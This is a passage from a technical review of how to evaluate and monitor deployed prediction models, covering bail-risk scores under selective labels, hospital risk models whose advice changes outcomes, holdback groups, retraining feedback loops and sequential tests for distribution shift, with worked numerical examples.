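The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, but its data still put bounds on how well the score could have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the score's recommendation with the judge's decision in each case. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

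Without the advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail. The court knows how these people behaved. The judge also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one. Suppose that 30% of the 195 committed a new crime, about the rate among everyone given a signature bond. If the score had decided these cases, it would have prevented 59 mistaken releases but required cash bail unnecessarily from 136 people. The other 89 cases can offset this only partly:

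| | Best case for the score | Worst case for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Would the 89 have offended? | None would | All would |
| Unnecessary cash bail, compared with the judge | 47 more | 136 more |
| Mistaken releases, compared with the judge | 59 fewer | 30 more |
| Wrong decisions in total | 12 fewer | 166 more |

On these figures, the score certainly leads to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge does, but it might make slightly fewer errors in total. The published results follow the same pattern, with the score alone producing significantly more unnecessary cash bail. For new crime, the data favour the judge only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, they don't show which is better. For violent crime, which is much rarer, the judge does better at any ratio above 0.35. The paper's abstract says that replacing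 the judge with the score gives worse performance, but doesn't mention that this depends on the ratio.

The researchers also gave the score's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too chose cash bail unnecessarily far more often than the judge did. They tested only one old model with one set of instructions. Unlike the judge, the model did not see the police officer's account of the arrest or hear from the lawyers. Because the method needs only a recommendation for each past case, researchers could test a current model on the same records without running a new trial.

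A harsh recommendation may also reflect the local formula more than the score. In a second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, the judges were usually harsher than the recommendations. Imai, Shin and colleagues report that judges working without the advice required cash bail where the recommendation was release in 52.7% of all their cases, compared with 9.4% in Dane County. The range of possible results for the score alone is far wider in Utah because, in about half of the cases, nobody saw what would have happened if the person had been released without cash bail.

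### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Most courts have never randomised advice, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release more people than others, so the lenient judges' records show what happened when the kind of defendant that strict judges detain was released.

Suppose lenient and strict judges each hear 10,000 similar cases. The lenient judges release 9,000 people, of whom 1,350 offend. The strict judges release 8,000, of whom 1,120 offend. An analyst uses the score to pick the 1,000 riskiest of the 9,000 people the lenient judges released. If 450 of those 1,000 offended, detaining all 1,000 would have left 8,000 people released and 900 offences. That is 220 fewer offences than under the strict judges, with the same number of people in jail. The analyst does not have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judges released all 9,000 people and it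 is known who offended.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used differences in leniency between judges to evaluate a machine-learning model. In simulations, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. There was a lot of room for improvement because strict judges detained extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. These figures assume that courts would follow the model's recommendations, but the Dane County judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases even after seeing it. The two studies also tested different models, so the null result in Dane County doesn't refute the simulations.

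The comparison works only if cases are assigned to judges at random. If experienced judges get the violent cases, their defendants differ from other judges' defendants. Strict judges may also impose tougher conditions on the people they release, and those conditions would then account for part of the difference in crime. In the example, the score was used only to choose among people whom a lenient judge had already agreed to release. The result therefore supports using the score as a second filter after a lenient judge, but it is not evidence about the 1,000 people whom even lenient judges detained. Kleinberg and colleagues had to try out several assumptions about such people.

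*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods that fill this gap by assuming that when several judges would all detain someone, that person would have offended if released. But judges can share a mistake. If they all overestimate the risk from homeless defendants, for example, the method records their mistake as the truth and rewards a model for repeating it.

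### Reweighting past decisions

An analyst who has only one judge's past decisions can let each released person also stand in for similar people whom the judge detained. If the judge released half of the people with a certain kind of record, each released person with that record counts as two. Let e(x) be the probability that the judge releases someone with record x. Then

share who would offend if released ≈ (1/n) × sum over released people of [Y / e(x)]

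where n is the number of cases and Y is 1 if the person offended and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to the 1,000 cases without advice in the earlier example.

| | No prior convictions | Prior convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Released | 450 (90%) | 250 (50%) |
| Released and offended | 45 | 60 |
| Each released person counts as | 1.11 people | 2 people |
| Would offend if all were released | 50 | 120 |

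An estimated 170 of the 1,000 people, or 17%, would offend if everyone were released, compared with 15% of those the judge released. This implies that 65 of the 300 detained people would have offended and 235 would not, so the judge made 340 wrong decisions: 105 mistaken releases and 235 unnecessary detentions. The analyst can test any other rule in the same way. For instance, detaining everyone with a prior conviction would lead to 50 mistaken releases and 380 unnecessary detentions, a total of 430 wrong decisions.

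Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review Stevenson and Doleac's study of a sentencing tool in Virginia. The study used a similar method. To estimate how often jailed people would have reoffended if released, it used the reoffending rate of released people with the same score.

Both methods assume that among people with the same record, those the judge detained were no more dangerous than those the judge released. This often fails, because judges act on facts missing from the analyst's data. Suppose that half of the 500 people with prior convictions had threatened a witness, and the judge detained exactly those 250 after reading about the threats in the police file. If 60% of those 250 would have offended, then 260 of the 1,000 defendants would offend if released, not 170, and the judge made 250 wrong decisions, not 340. Adding more cases of the same kind would not correct these errors, but it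 would make the estimates look more precise.

Adding the threats to the data would not fix this example, because the judge released nobody who had made one. With e(x) at zero, there are no released people whose behaviour could be used to estimate what this group would have done. The law can also cause this problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. A very low probability also causes trouble. If the judge releases one person in 50, that person's behaviour counts for 50 people and can greatly change the estimate.

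Knowing facts that are missing from the data does not always make judges more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address hardly predicted misconduct. An analyst therefore can't assume either that the people detained were more dangerous than their records suggest or that they weren't.

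The best remedy is to collect everything the judge saw. In Utah, judges decided from files without a hearing, and Imai, Shin and colleagues obtained those files for 9,855 cases, including the police officers' written accounts. They used a language model to convert the text into numbers that they could adjust for. Reweighting is therefore much more believable there than in Dane County, where lawyers could tell the judge things that were not recorded in the data.

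### Reporting a range

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data generally support only a range of answers when important facts may be missing. In the example without advice, anywhere from 0 to 300 of the detained people could have offended if released, so the share of all defendants who would offend if released is between 10.5% and 40.5%. In the group with advice, the range is 9% to 39%. Because defendants were randomly assigned, the true share should be the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. It therefore lies between 10.5% and 39%, a range only slightly narrower than that from either group alone.

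Assumptions can narrow the range further. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods that assume a limit on how much the missing facts could matter. For example, an analyst might assume that detained people were at least as likely to offend as released people with the same record, but no more than twice as likely. Reweighting put the number of detained people who would have offended at 65, so under this assumption the number is between 65 and 130, and the share of all defendants who would offend is 17% to 23.5%. The true figure in the example with the threats was 26%, which is outside this range because the assumption was wrong: detained people with prior convictions were 2.5 times as likely to offend as released people with the same record.

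The data can't show whether detained people are at most two or at most three times as likely to offend as released people with the same record, but an analyst can work out how large that ratio would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose a county will release more people if fewer than 20% of all defendants would offend. The reweighted estimate of 17% meets that condition, and the condition would still be met if the ratio were less than about 1.5.

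People who know the court could read a sample of detained defendants' files and judge whether that is plausible. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, so the paper uses experts' opinions on the uncertain cases. These opinions are imperfect, and least useful when the experts share the beliefs that led to the original decisions.

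## What can outcome records show once the advice has changed the outcomes?

Hospitals record an outcome for almost every patient, so they have fewer missing outcomes than courts. But when staff act on a model's predictions, they change some of the outcomes it was predicting. Researchers call this effect performativity, and it can make a helpful model look inaccurate or a harmful one look accurate.

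### A useful model that looks broken

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician who sees a high score can book a follow-up appointment for five days later.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 30% risk of readmission under usual care. Staff book follow-up for all of them, which halves the risk, so 150 patients come back instead of 300. An analyst who compares the predicted 30% with the observed 15% will wrongly conclude that the model overstates the risk by a factor of two.

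The model's ranking will also look worse. Suppose another 1,000 patients have a correct score of 10% and get no follow-up appointment. Without appointments, the AUC across all 2,000 patients would have been 0.66. With them, it is 0.56, which is not much better than guessing, even though the hospital has prevented 150 readmissions.

A useless model could produce the same records. If the first group's risk had been 15% and the appointments made no difference, the hospital would also see a prediction of 30% and a readmission rate of 15%. The hospital should keep a useful model and drop a useless one, but it can't tell which it has from the outcomes of patients whose clinicians all saw the score.

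### A harmful model that looks accurate

The opposite can happen when a forecast of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

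The table adds invented survival figures for 100 patients of each kind.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Slow-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before the model | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing only, following the forecast | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |
| Fast-growing only | 40 | 55 | 0.58 |

Following the forecast leads to 20 more deaths, yet the AUC rises, because the patients with poor forecasts now do even worse. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have avoided as many courses of radiotherapy and led to five more deaths instead of 20, but the AUC would have fallen slightly. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even without extreme treatment effects.

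These cases are hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a policy could stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, doctors won't find out, because none of them receive it.

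Some forecasts change only how the predicted outcome comes about, such as when doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these forecasts as self-fulfilling too, because they also stop doctors from learning.

The same change in AUC can therefore be a sign of benefit or harm, depending on who was treated before the model was introduced. In the readmission example, nobody had follow-up until the model directed it to high-risk patients, so a lower AUC was a sign of benefit. In the radiotherapy example, everybody had been treated before, and afterwards only patients with good forecasts were, so a higher AUC was a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that these interpretations hold when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.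 Few hospitals meet these conditions, so a rise or fall in AUC is at best a clue to whether the model helped patients.

They also prove that, in the same setting, a model that was calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated in use has not improved anyone's outcome. Staff either treat the same patients as before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference.

### Correct alerts and prevented harm

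Accuracy measured on old records, from before anyone acted on the model, avoids this distortion but doesn't show how many bad outcomes the model would prevent. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain that the number of correct alerts is only an upper limit on the number prevented, which the hospital would reach if every response worked.

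If the response to an alert multiplies every patient's risk by the same factor ρ, then

outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × correct alerts

If ρ is 0.5, a model with 100 correct alerts prevents 50 bad outcomes and one with 80 prevents 40, so the more sensitive model is better. This reasoning fails if, as in the earlier sepsis example, treatment would save only some of the patients at risk. Of two models with the same sensitivity, one that mostly flags patients too ill to save will prevent far fewer deaths.

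Timing also matters. Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as objects drifting along a line, where crossing a mark meant a bad outcome. An alert triggered a push away from the mark, but the push could come too late to prevent the crossing. They counted correct alerts in records made without pushes, then ran a simulated trial with 1,000 patients for each alert threshold and 1,000 with no alerts.

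| Risk threshold | Correct alerts in the old records | Positive predictive value | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 of 908 | 77% | 606 |
| 40% | 348 of 435 | 80% | 74 |
| 60% | 98 of 136 | 72% | 0 |
| 80% | 13 of 21 | 62% | 27 |

Someone who chose the threshold with the highest positive predictive value would have picked 40% and prevented 74 outcomes instead of 606. The value in the last row exceeds its upper limit of 13 because the groups in the trial also differed by chance. These effect sizes don't apply to hospitals, but treatments there, such as antibiotics for sepsis, can also come too late.

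For a model that updates its predictions throughout a hospital stay, Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only each patient's first alert in old records. In live use, the response to that alert could change all the patient's later readings, so the old records don't show what would happen after it.

### Monitoring only the untreated patients

Once the model is in use, a hospital could try to avoid the problem by checking its predictions only on patients who got no extra treatment. Their outcomes are unaltered, but staff chose which patients to treat, so the untreated ones may differ from the rest. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 30%, and staff book follow-up for the half who live alone. Without follow-up, 40% of that half and 20% of the others would be readmitted. The untreated patients therefore have a readmission rate of 20%, and the model again seems to overstate risk, although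 30% would be right for the whole group if nobody got follow-up.

Even when staff choose at random whom to follow up among patients with the same score, a change in how much they trust the model can look like a change in the model. For example, 1,000 patients have a correct score of 10% and another 1,000 have a correct score of 30%. Staff book follow-up for 20% of the 30% group in January and for 80% of it in June.

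| Among patients without follow-up | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers who come back | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| High scorers who come back | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The AUC falls because fewer high-risk patients remain in the comparison. The readmission rate at each score stays the same. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitoring this rate among untreated patients with the same score and, where necessary, the same values of other recorded features that influence treatment.

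Their method uses a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small differences until they become too large to blame on chance. For each untreated patient i, let p be the expected probability of the outcome, based on earlier patients with similar scores and features, and let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. In its simplest form, the chart shows

C(t) = largest value of |sum of (Yᵢ − pᵢ) from patient s to patient t|, over all starting points s

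If 42 of the last 100 patients came back when 30 were expected, the sum for that stretch is 12. Trying every starting point lets the chart detect a recent change that a long run of normal results would hide. The full version also weights the differences by patients' features, so it can detect a change that affects only some patients.

Because the chart tests again after every patient, it has many chances to raise a false alarm. To limit these, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulate many charts for the same sequence of untreated patients, assuming that nothing has changed. They set the alarm limit so that only a chosen share of the charts, such as 10%, ever cross it. The limit takes account of which patients staff left untreated, so a shift in treatment habits doesn't by itself cause extra false alarms. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate was close to the target when there was enough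 initial data, but too high when there was little.

The method needs one of two assumptions. The first, which reweighting also relies on, is that staff's choice of whom to treat was unrelated to risk among patients with the same score and recorded features. The second is that any difference in risk between treated and untreated patients stays constant. If untreated patients with a score of 30% have always had a readmission rate of 20%, that level is misleading, but a rise to 26% still indicates that risk has gone up by six points. A hospital can't confirm either assumption from outcome records alone.

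When clinicians trust a model too much, its deterioration can also take longer to detect. In one set of simulations, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect the change because hardly any of those patients remained untreated.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tried the method on 2,434 past surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. Their model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, and they counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. They trained the model on records up to May 2019 and started the chart in mid-December, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The researchers suggest that the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and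 how healthy they were, and that the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs.

The alarm is plausible, but no clinician had used this model, so its predictions could not have altered the outcomes. The exercise tests whether the chart can detect a change, but not how well it works when predictions affect outcomes. The analysis also assumed that staff's treatment choices depended on nothing relevant beyond the score. New prescribing habits could have made that assumption false, and the alarm might then partly reflect a change in which patients went untreated.

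### What a holdback group recovers

A hospital can avoid relying on those assumptions by choosing at random who goes without the advice. Suppose it hides the score for 100 of the 1,000 patients with a 30% risk and gives them usual care. About 30 will come back, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The 95% interval is roughly 21% to 39%. This is consistent with the model's 30% and rules out 15%, so the hospital can see that the model has not been predicting twice the true risk. The hospital would need about 900 patients to reduce the margin of error to three percentage points.

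Comparing the same patients also shows whether the advice helps. Of the 900 whose clinicians saw the score, about 135 (15%) are readmitted, compared with about 30% of the 100 whose clinicians did not see it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 6 to 24. Withholding the score to learn this leads to about 15 extra readmissions among those 100 patients.

Usual care may include some follow-up, since clinicians can spot high-risk patients without a score. The holdback group therefore measures risk without the model's advice, which may differ from risk without treatment. If the 30% was meant to be the risk with no follow-up, and clinicians booked follow-up for a third of the group anyway, only about 25% would come back. To measure risk with no follow-up, the hospital would have to randomise the follow-up appointments themselves, which is harder to justify.

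### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Some predictions have no effect on outcomes, and ordinary accuracy checks work well for them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for such an effect that can be run before anyone builds a model. Researchers randomly assign each case a prediction of "yes" or "no", let people act on it, and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference beyond chance means that the predictions altered outcomes.

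If a share α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other have the outcome, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the minimum number of cases per group as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

If readmission rates are 30% and 15%, the expected difference only just reaches significance with about 60 patients per group. That is too few for a reliable test, which would miss a real difference of this size about half the time. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting it gives about 120 per group. If the rates were 30% and 28%, the two numbers would be about 4,000 and 8,100. Some effects will therefore be too small to detect in any affordable test.

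Most of the evidence for the method comes from simulations and from real datasets to which Gower-Winter and Krempl added artificial effects. They also tried it on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks on men's items (p = 0.014), but the effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. They found no sign of an effect for women's items. An item's position isn't really a prediction, so this result shows that the statistics work on real data but provides little evidence about predictions.

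The test can also miss effects that cancel out, for instance if a prediction helps some patients and harms as many others. In a hospital, the test would require giving doctors random forecasts, which could be dangerous. Hiding a real score from a holdback group is safer and directly tests the advice the hospital plans to use.

### Retraining on altered records

Retraining a model because a misleading report makes it look inaccurate can harm patients. If the hospital retrains its readmission model on records in which follow-up has already reduced readmissions, the 1,000 patients' score drops from 30% to 15%. If staff book follow-up only for patients who score above 20%, the next 1,000 similar patients get none, and 300 of them are readmitted instead of 150. Retraining on those records raises the score back to 30%, and the cycle can start again.

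*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of QRISK3, a score for cardiovascular risk. A high score may prompt a doctor to prescribe blood-pressure drugs, which lower the patient's risk. A new version trained on those patients would underestimate the danger of high blood pressure.

Repeated retraining can also settle on a score that matches outcomes only because of the treatment it prompts. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% might prompt moderate treatment that brings the risk to 30%. The score is then perfectly calibrated, but the patient gets milder treatment than a 50% risk would justify.

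*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This could reduce the problem, but doctors probably saw some reason for hope in those patients, so they may not be typical. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even when a hospital records every treatment, it is hard to tell how much the score influenced a decision.

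One paper recommends retraining the model on a holdback group of patients whose care is not guided by its score. The group must be large enough to make the new model accurate for everyone else, but a larger group leaves more people without a useful score. The paper estimates the best size for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a group of about 10,300 women and another about 13,300, or roughly 3% of the total. These figures are illustrative because the original patient data were not public and part of the calculation used simulated records.

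The harm to the women held back appears small in this example. The paper gives two figures for the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score, 2.2% and 2.35%. With its estimated total of about 8,170 cases, these rates imply roughly 17 or 32 extra cases among the 10,300 women.

### Is it fair to withhold the advice?

A patient in a holdback group may miss treatment that the advice would have prompted. The usual defence of holdbacks is that nobody has shown that the advice helps, which is often true. The Kenyan trial, for example, could not establish whether AI Consult reduced treatment failures. Advice can also do harm, as in the radiotherapy example, which patients in the holdback group would avoid.

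This reply weakens as evidence builds up. After the first 1,000 patients in the readmission example, the hospital has good evidence that follow-up prompted by the score prevents readmissions. It can no longer justify withholding that follow-up from another 100 patients by saying the benefit is unknown.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a different argument for a holdback group, which applies even when the score works. If the link between patients' features and their risk changes over time, the score will become inaccurate, and the hospital needs outcomes the score hasn't influenced to correct it. Any harm from holding patients back falls only on those patients, whereas an outdated or badly retrained score affects everybody. Under their assumptions, the total harm from never updating the score, or from retraining it on records it has influenced, grows at least in proportion to the number of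 patients. With a well-chosen holdback group and update schedule, eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the harm.

Holdback groups put some patients at risk to benefit later ones, and a lower total cost doesn't settle whether this is fair to them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, and that predictions there will have to be less accurate. They find holdback groups easier to defend where usual care is often adequate and the condition isn't life-threatening, such as tooth decay.

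## How can a shift in operating conditions be caught before outcomes are known?

A holdback group shows how well a model performs only once its patients' outcomes are known, which takes 30 days for readmissions and about two years for interval cancers. A model can go wrong much sooner, for instance when a hospital replaces a scanner. Analysts can see the model's inputs and scores immediately, so they can check those for changes while they wait for outcomes.

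### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a sepsis model uses only a patient's age. It correctly gives patients under 70 a risk of 2% and older patients a risk of 10%. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 are 70 or older, so 36 of the 1,000 develop sepsis. Conditions could change in three ways.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. A nearby hospital for older people closes, and half of the patients are now 70 or older.
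- Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, while the people who have it look the same as before. In a bad winter, sepsis becomes twice as common, but septic patients have the same mix of ages.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. A new infection causes more sepsis in patients under 70 and has no effect on the others.

| | Patients aged 70 or older | True risk, under 70 | True risk, 70 or older | Septic patients per 1,000 |
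|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 2% | 10% | 36 |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 10% | 60 |
| Label shift | 21.3% | 4.1% | 18.8% | 72 |
| Concept shift | 20% | 6.5% | 10% | 72 |

The model gives scores of 2% and 10% in every row. Those scores are still right after the covariate shift, so the model needs no repair, although staff have more septic patients to treat. A change in inputs does harm when the new patients are unlike those the model was trained on. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses age and sepsis as an example. It describes a shift towards younger adults as harmless, because the training data include many such patients and their risk is easier to predict. A shift towards patients much older than those in the training data could be harmful.

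After the label shift, both scores are about half what they should be, but older patients are still at higher risk, so the ranking is still correct. An analyst who knew the new rate of sepsis could correct both scores by multiplying their odds by 2.08.

The concept shift is the hardest to catch. The model now understates the risk for younger patients by a factor of three, but the patients' ages and scores are the same as before. No check on inputs or scores could detect this, however much data it used. The hospital needs outcomes, or early signs of them such as positive blood cultures.

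### Comparing old inputs with new ones

A two-sample test asks how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between an old sample and a new one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Banks, which have long monitored credit scores, often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. The analyst divides an input or score into bands and calculates

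PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. For the covariate shift in the example, the calculation is:

| Age | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.47 | 0.14 |
| 70 or older | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
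| PSI | | | | | 0.42 |

The population stability index (PSI) is far above 0.25 for the one shift that left the scores correct, but it is 0.001 for the label shift and zero for the concept shift. A hospital that relied on the PSI would miss both harmful shifts and investigate only the harmless one.

Sample size affects the two methods differently. A two-sample test with 1,000 patients before and 1,000 after would probably miss the label shift, which raises the share of older patients by only 1.3 points. With 10,000 in each sample, it would detect it about two times in three. With enough data, a test also detects differences too small to matter. The PSI measures the size of a difference, but it is unreliable in small samples. With ten bands and 100 patients in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

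### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If a hospital tests a fresh batch of patients every day, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

After a few months, a false alarm is almost certain. The analyst could use a stricter level for each daily test, such as 0.05 / 30, but this requires deciding in advance how long to monitor. A model may stay in use for years, and dividing 0.05 over that many days would make each test less likely to detect a real change.

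False alarms can be expensive. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give the examples of a factory that stops its production line and a lender that starts refusing loans by default. After investigating several false alarms, staff may also start ignoring new ones, as nurses do with a sepsis alert that is usually wrong.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

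Some tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however long they run. Such a test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and no gain is expected, so a large gain is evidence against the claim.

Timans and colleagues multiply the stake after each case by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is what the analyst observes, ε is the highest average value of z that the analyst will tolerate, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the case. They use the formula for a model's errors, but it works for any quantity between 0 and 1. In the sepsis example, let z be 1 for a patient aged 70 or older and 0 for anyone else, with ε at 0.2 and λ at 2. An older patient multiplies the stake by 2.6 and a younger one by 0.6. If 20% of patients are older, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.6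 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the bet is fair.

| Patient | Age | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 or older | 2.6 | 2.60 |
| 2 | Under 70 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 70 or older | 2.6 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 70 or older | 2.6 | 10.55 |
| 5 | Under 70 | 0.6 | 6.33 |
| 6 | 70 or older | 2.6 | 16.45 |
| 7 | 70 or older | 2.6 | 42.77 |

The alarm goes off at the seventh patient, when the stake passes 20. That threshold comes from Ville's inequality, a result from 1939. If the bets are fair or unfavourable and M(t) is the stake after t cases, then

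P(M(t) ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, 1/α is 20. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, whether the hospital monitors for a week or ten years, so analysts can check the stake after every patient and stop whenever they like.

Most models have many inputs, so analysts usually reduce each case to one number for how unusual it is. They then calculate a conformal p-value, the share of cases at least as unusual as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a test that bets on low p-values and raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α. Under the betting rule in *WATCH*, a bet on unusual cases multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a case with a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45. Even if every case were extremely unusual, the stake would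 take eight cases to reach 20, the threshold when α is 0.05.

### Adapting to a harmless change

The bet on patients' ages raised an alarm over the covariate shift, even though the shift did no harm. *WATCH* tries to avoid such alarms by running two bets at once. One uses only the inputs. The other uses the size of the model's prediction errors, and only this bet can raise an alarm.

When the bet on inputs detects a change, the software adjusts the other bet. It estimates how much more or less common each kind of patient has become and weights past patients to match. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, each older patient in the reference data counts as 2.5 patients and each younger one as 0.625. The software then compares the model's new errors with those expected for the new mix of patients. If they are about the same, the stake doesn't grow and no alarm follows.

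The two bets together also suggest a cause. If both detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the bet on errors does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. A label shift could produce the same pattern, because it alters the risk at each age but hardly changes the mix of ages. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) offers a way to tell these two causes apart, using one bet that compares cases only with others that had the same outcome and another that tracks how common each outcome is.

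Prinster and colleagues tested the adjustment on a survey of medical expenses. They gave the model 3,000 cases in sequence and changed the mix of people after the 500th. For each person, the model predicted a range that was meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The change was harmless because, without adjustment, the ranges contained the true value more often than before. A standard betting test still raised an alarm, while *WATCH* narrowed the ranges and raised no alarm.

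They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets and counted how many cases each method needed to detect it. All the methods in this comparison limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Average delay, in cases | *WATCH* | Standard betting test | Direct tracking of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
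| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

*WATCH* detected shifts three to five times as fast as tracking the error rate. It was no faster than the standard betting test, but it raised fewer needless alarms. Its speed advantage over error tracking depends on the strict limit on false alarms. When the researchers instead allowed an average of one false alarm every 20,000 cases, *WATCH* took 102 cases to detect the shift in medical expenses, against 111 for error tracking. The delays were 156 against 154 for bike hire and 143 against 193 for superconductors.

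The bet on errors can't start until outcomes arrive, and in these experiments each outcome followed its prediction immediately. A hospital that learns within a day whether a patient had sepsis could use the method almost as tested. For the first two years, a breast-screening programme could use only the bet on inputs, which can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

### Keeping later data out of the comparison

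Standard betting tests add every new case to the reference data, which weakens the evidence after a shift. Suppose the reference data contain 1,000 patients, 20% of them aged 70 or older, and then 1,000 more patients arrive, half of them in that age group. Older patients now make up 35% of the combined data, so the next older patient looks less unusual than the first did. If a shift was present from the first day of monitoring and the test has no earlier data, it has no cases from before the shift to compare with the new ones.

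In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a standard betting test 50 times on a shift that cut a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Only a small fraction of the runs detected the shift, even when the test data included some normal data from before it.

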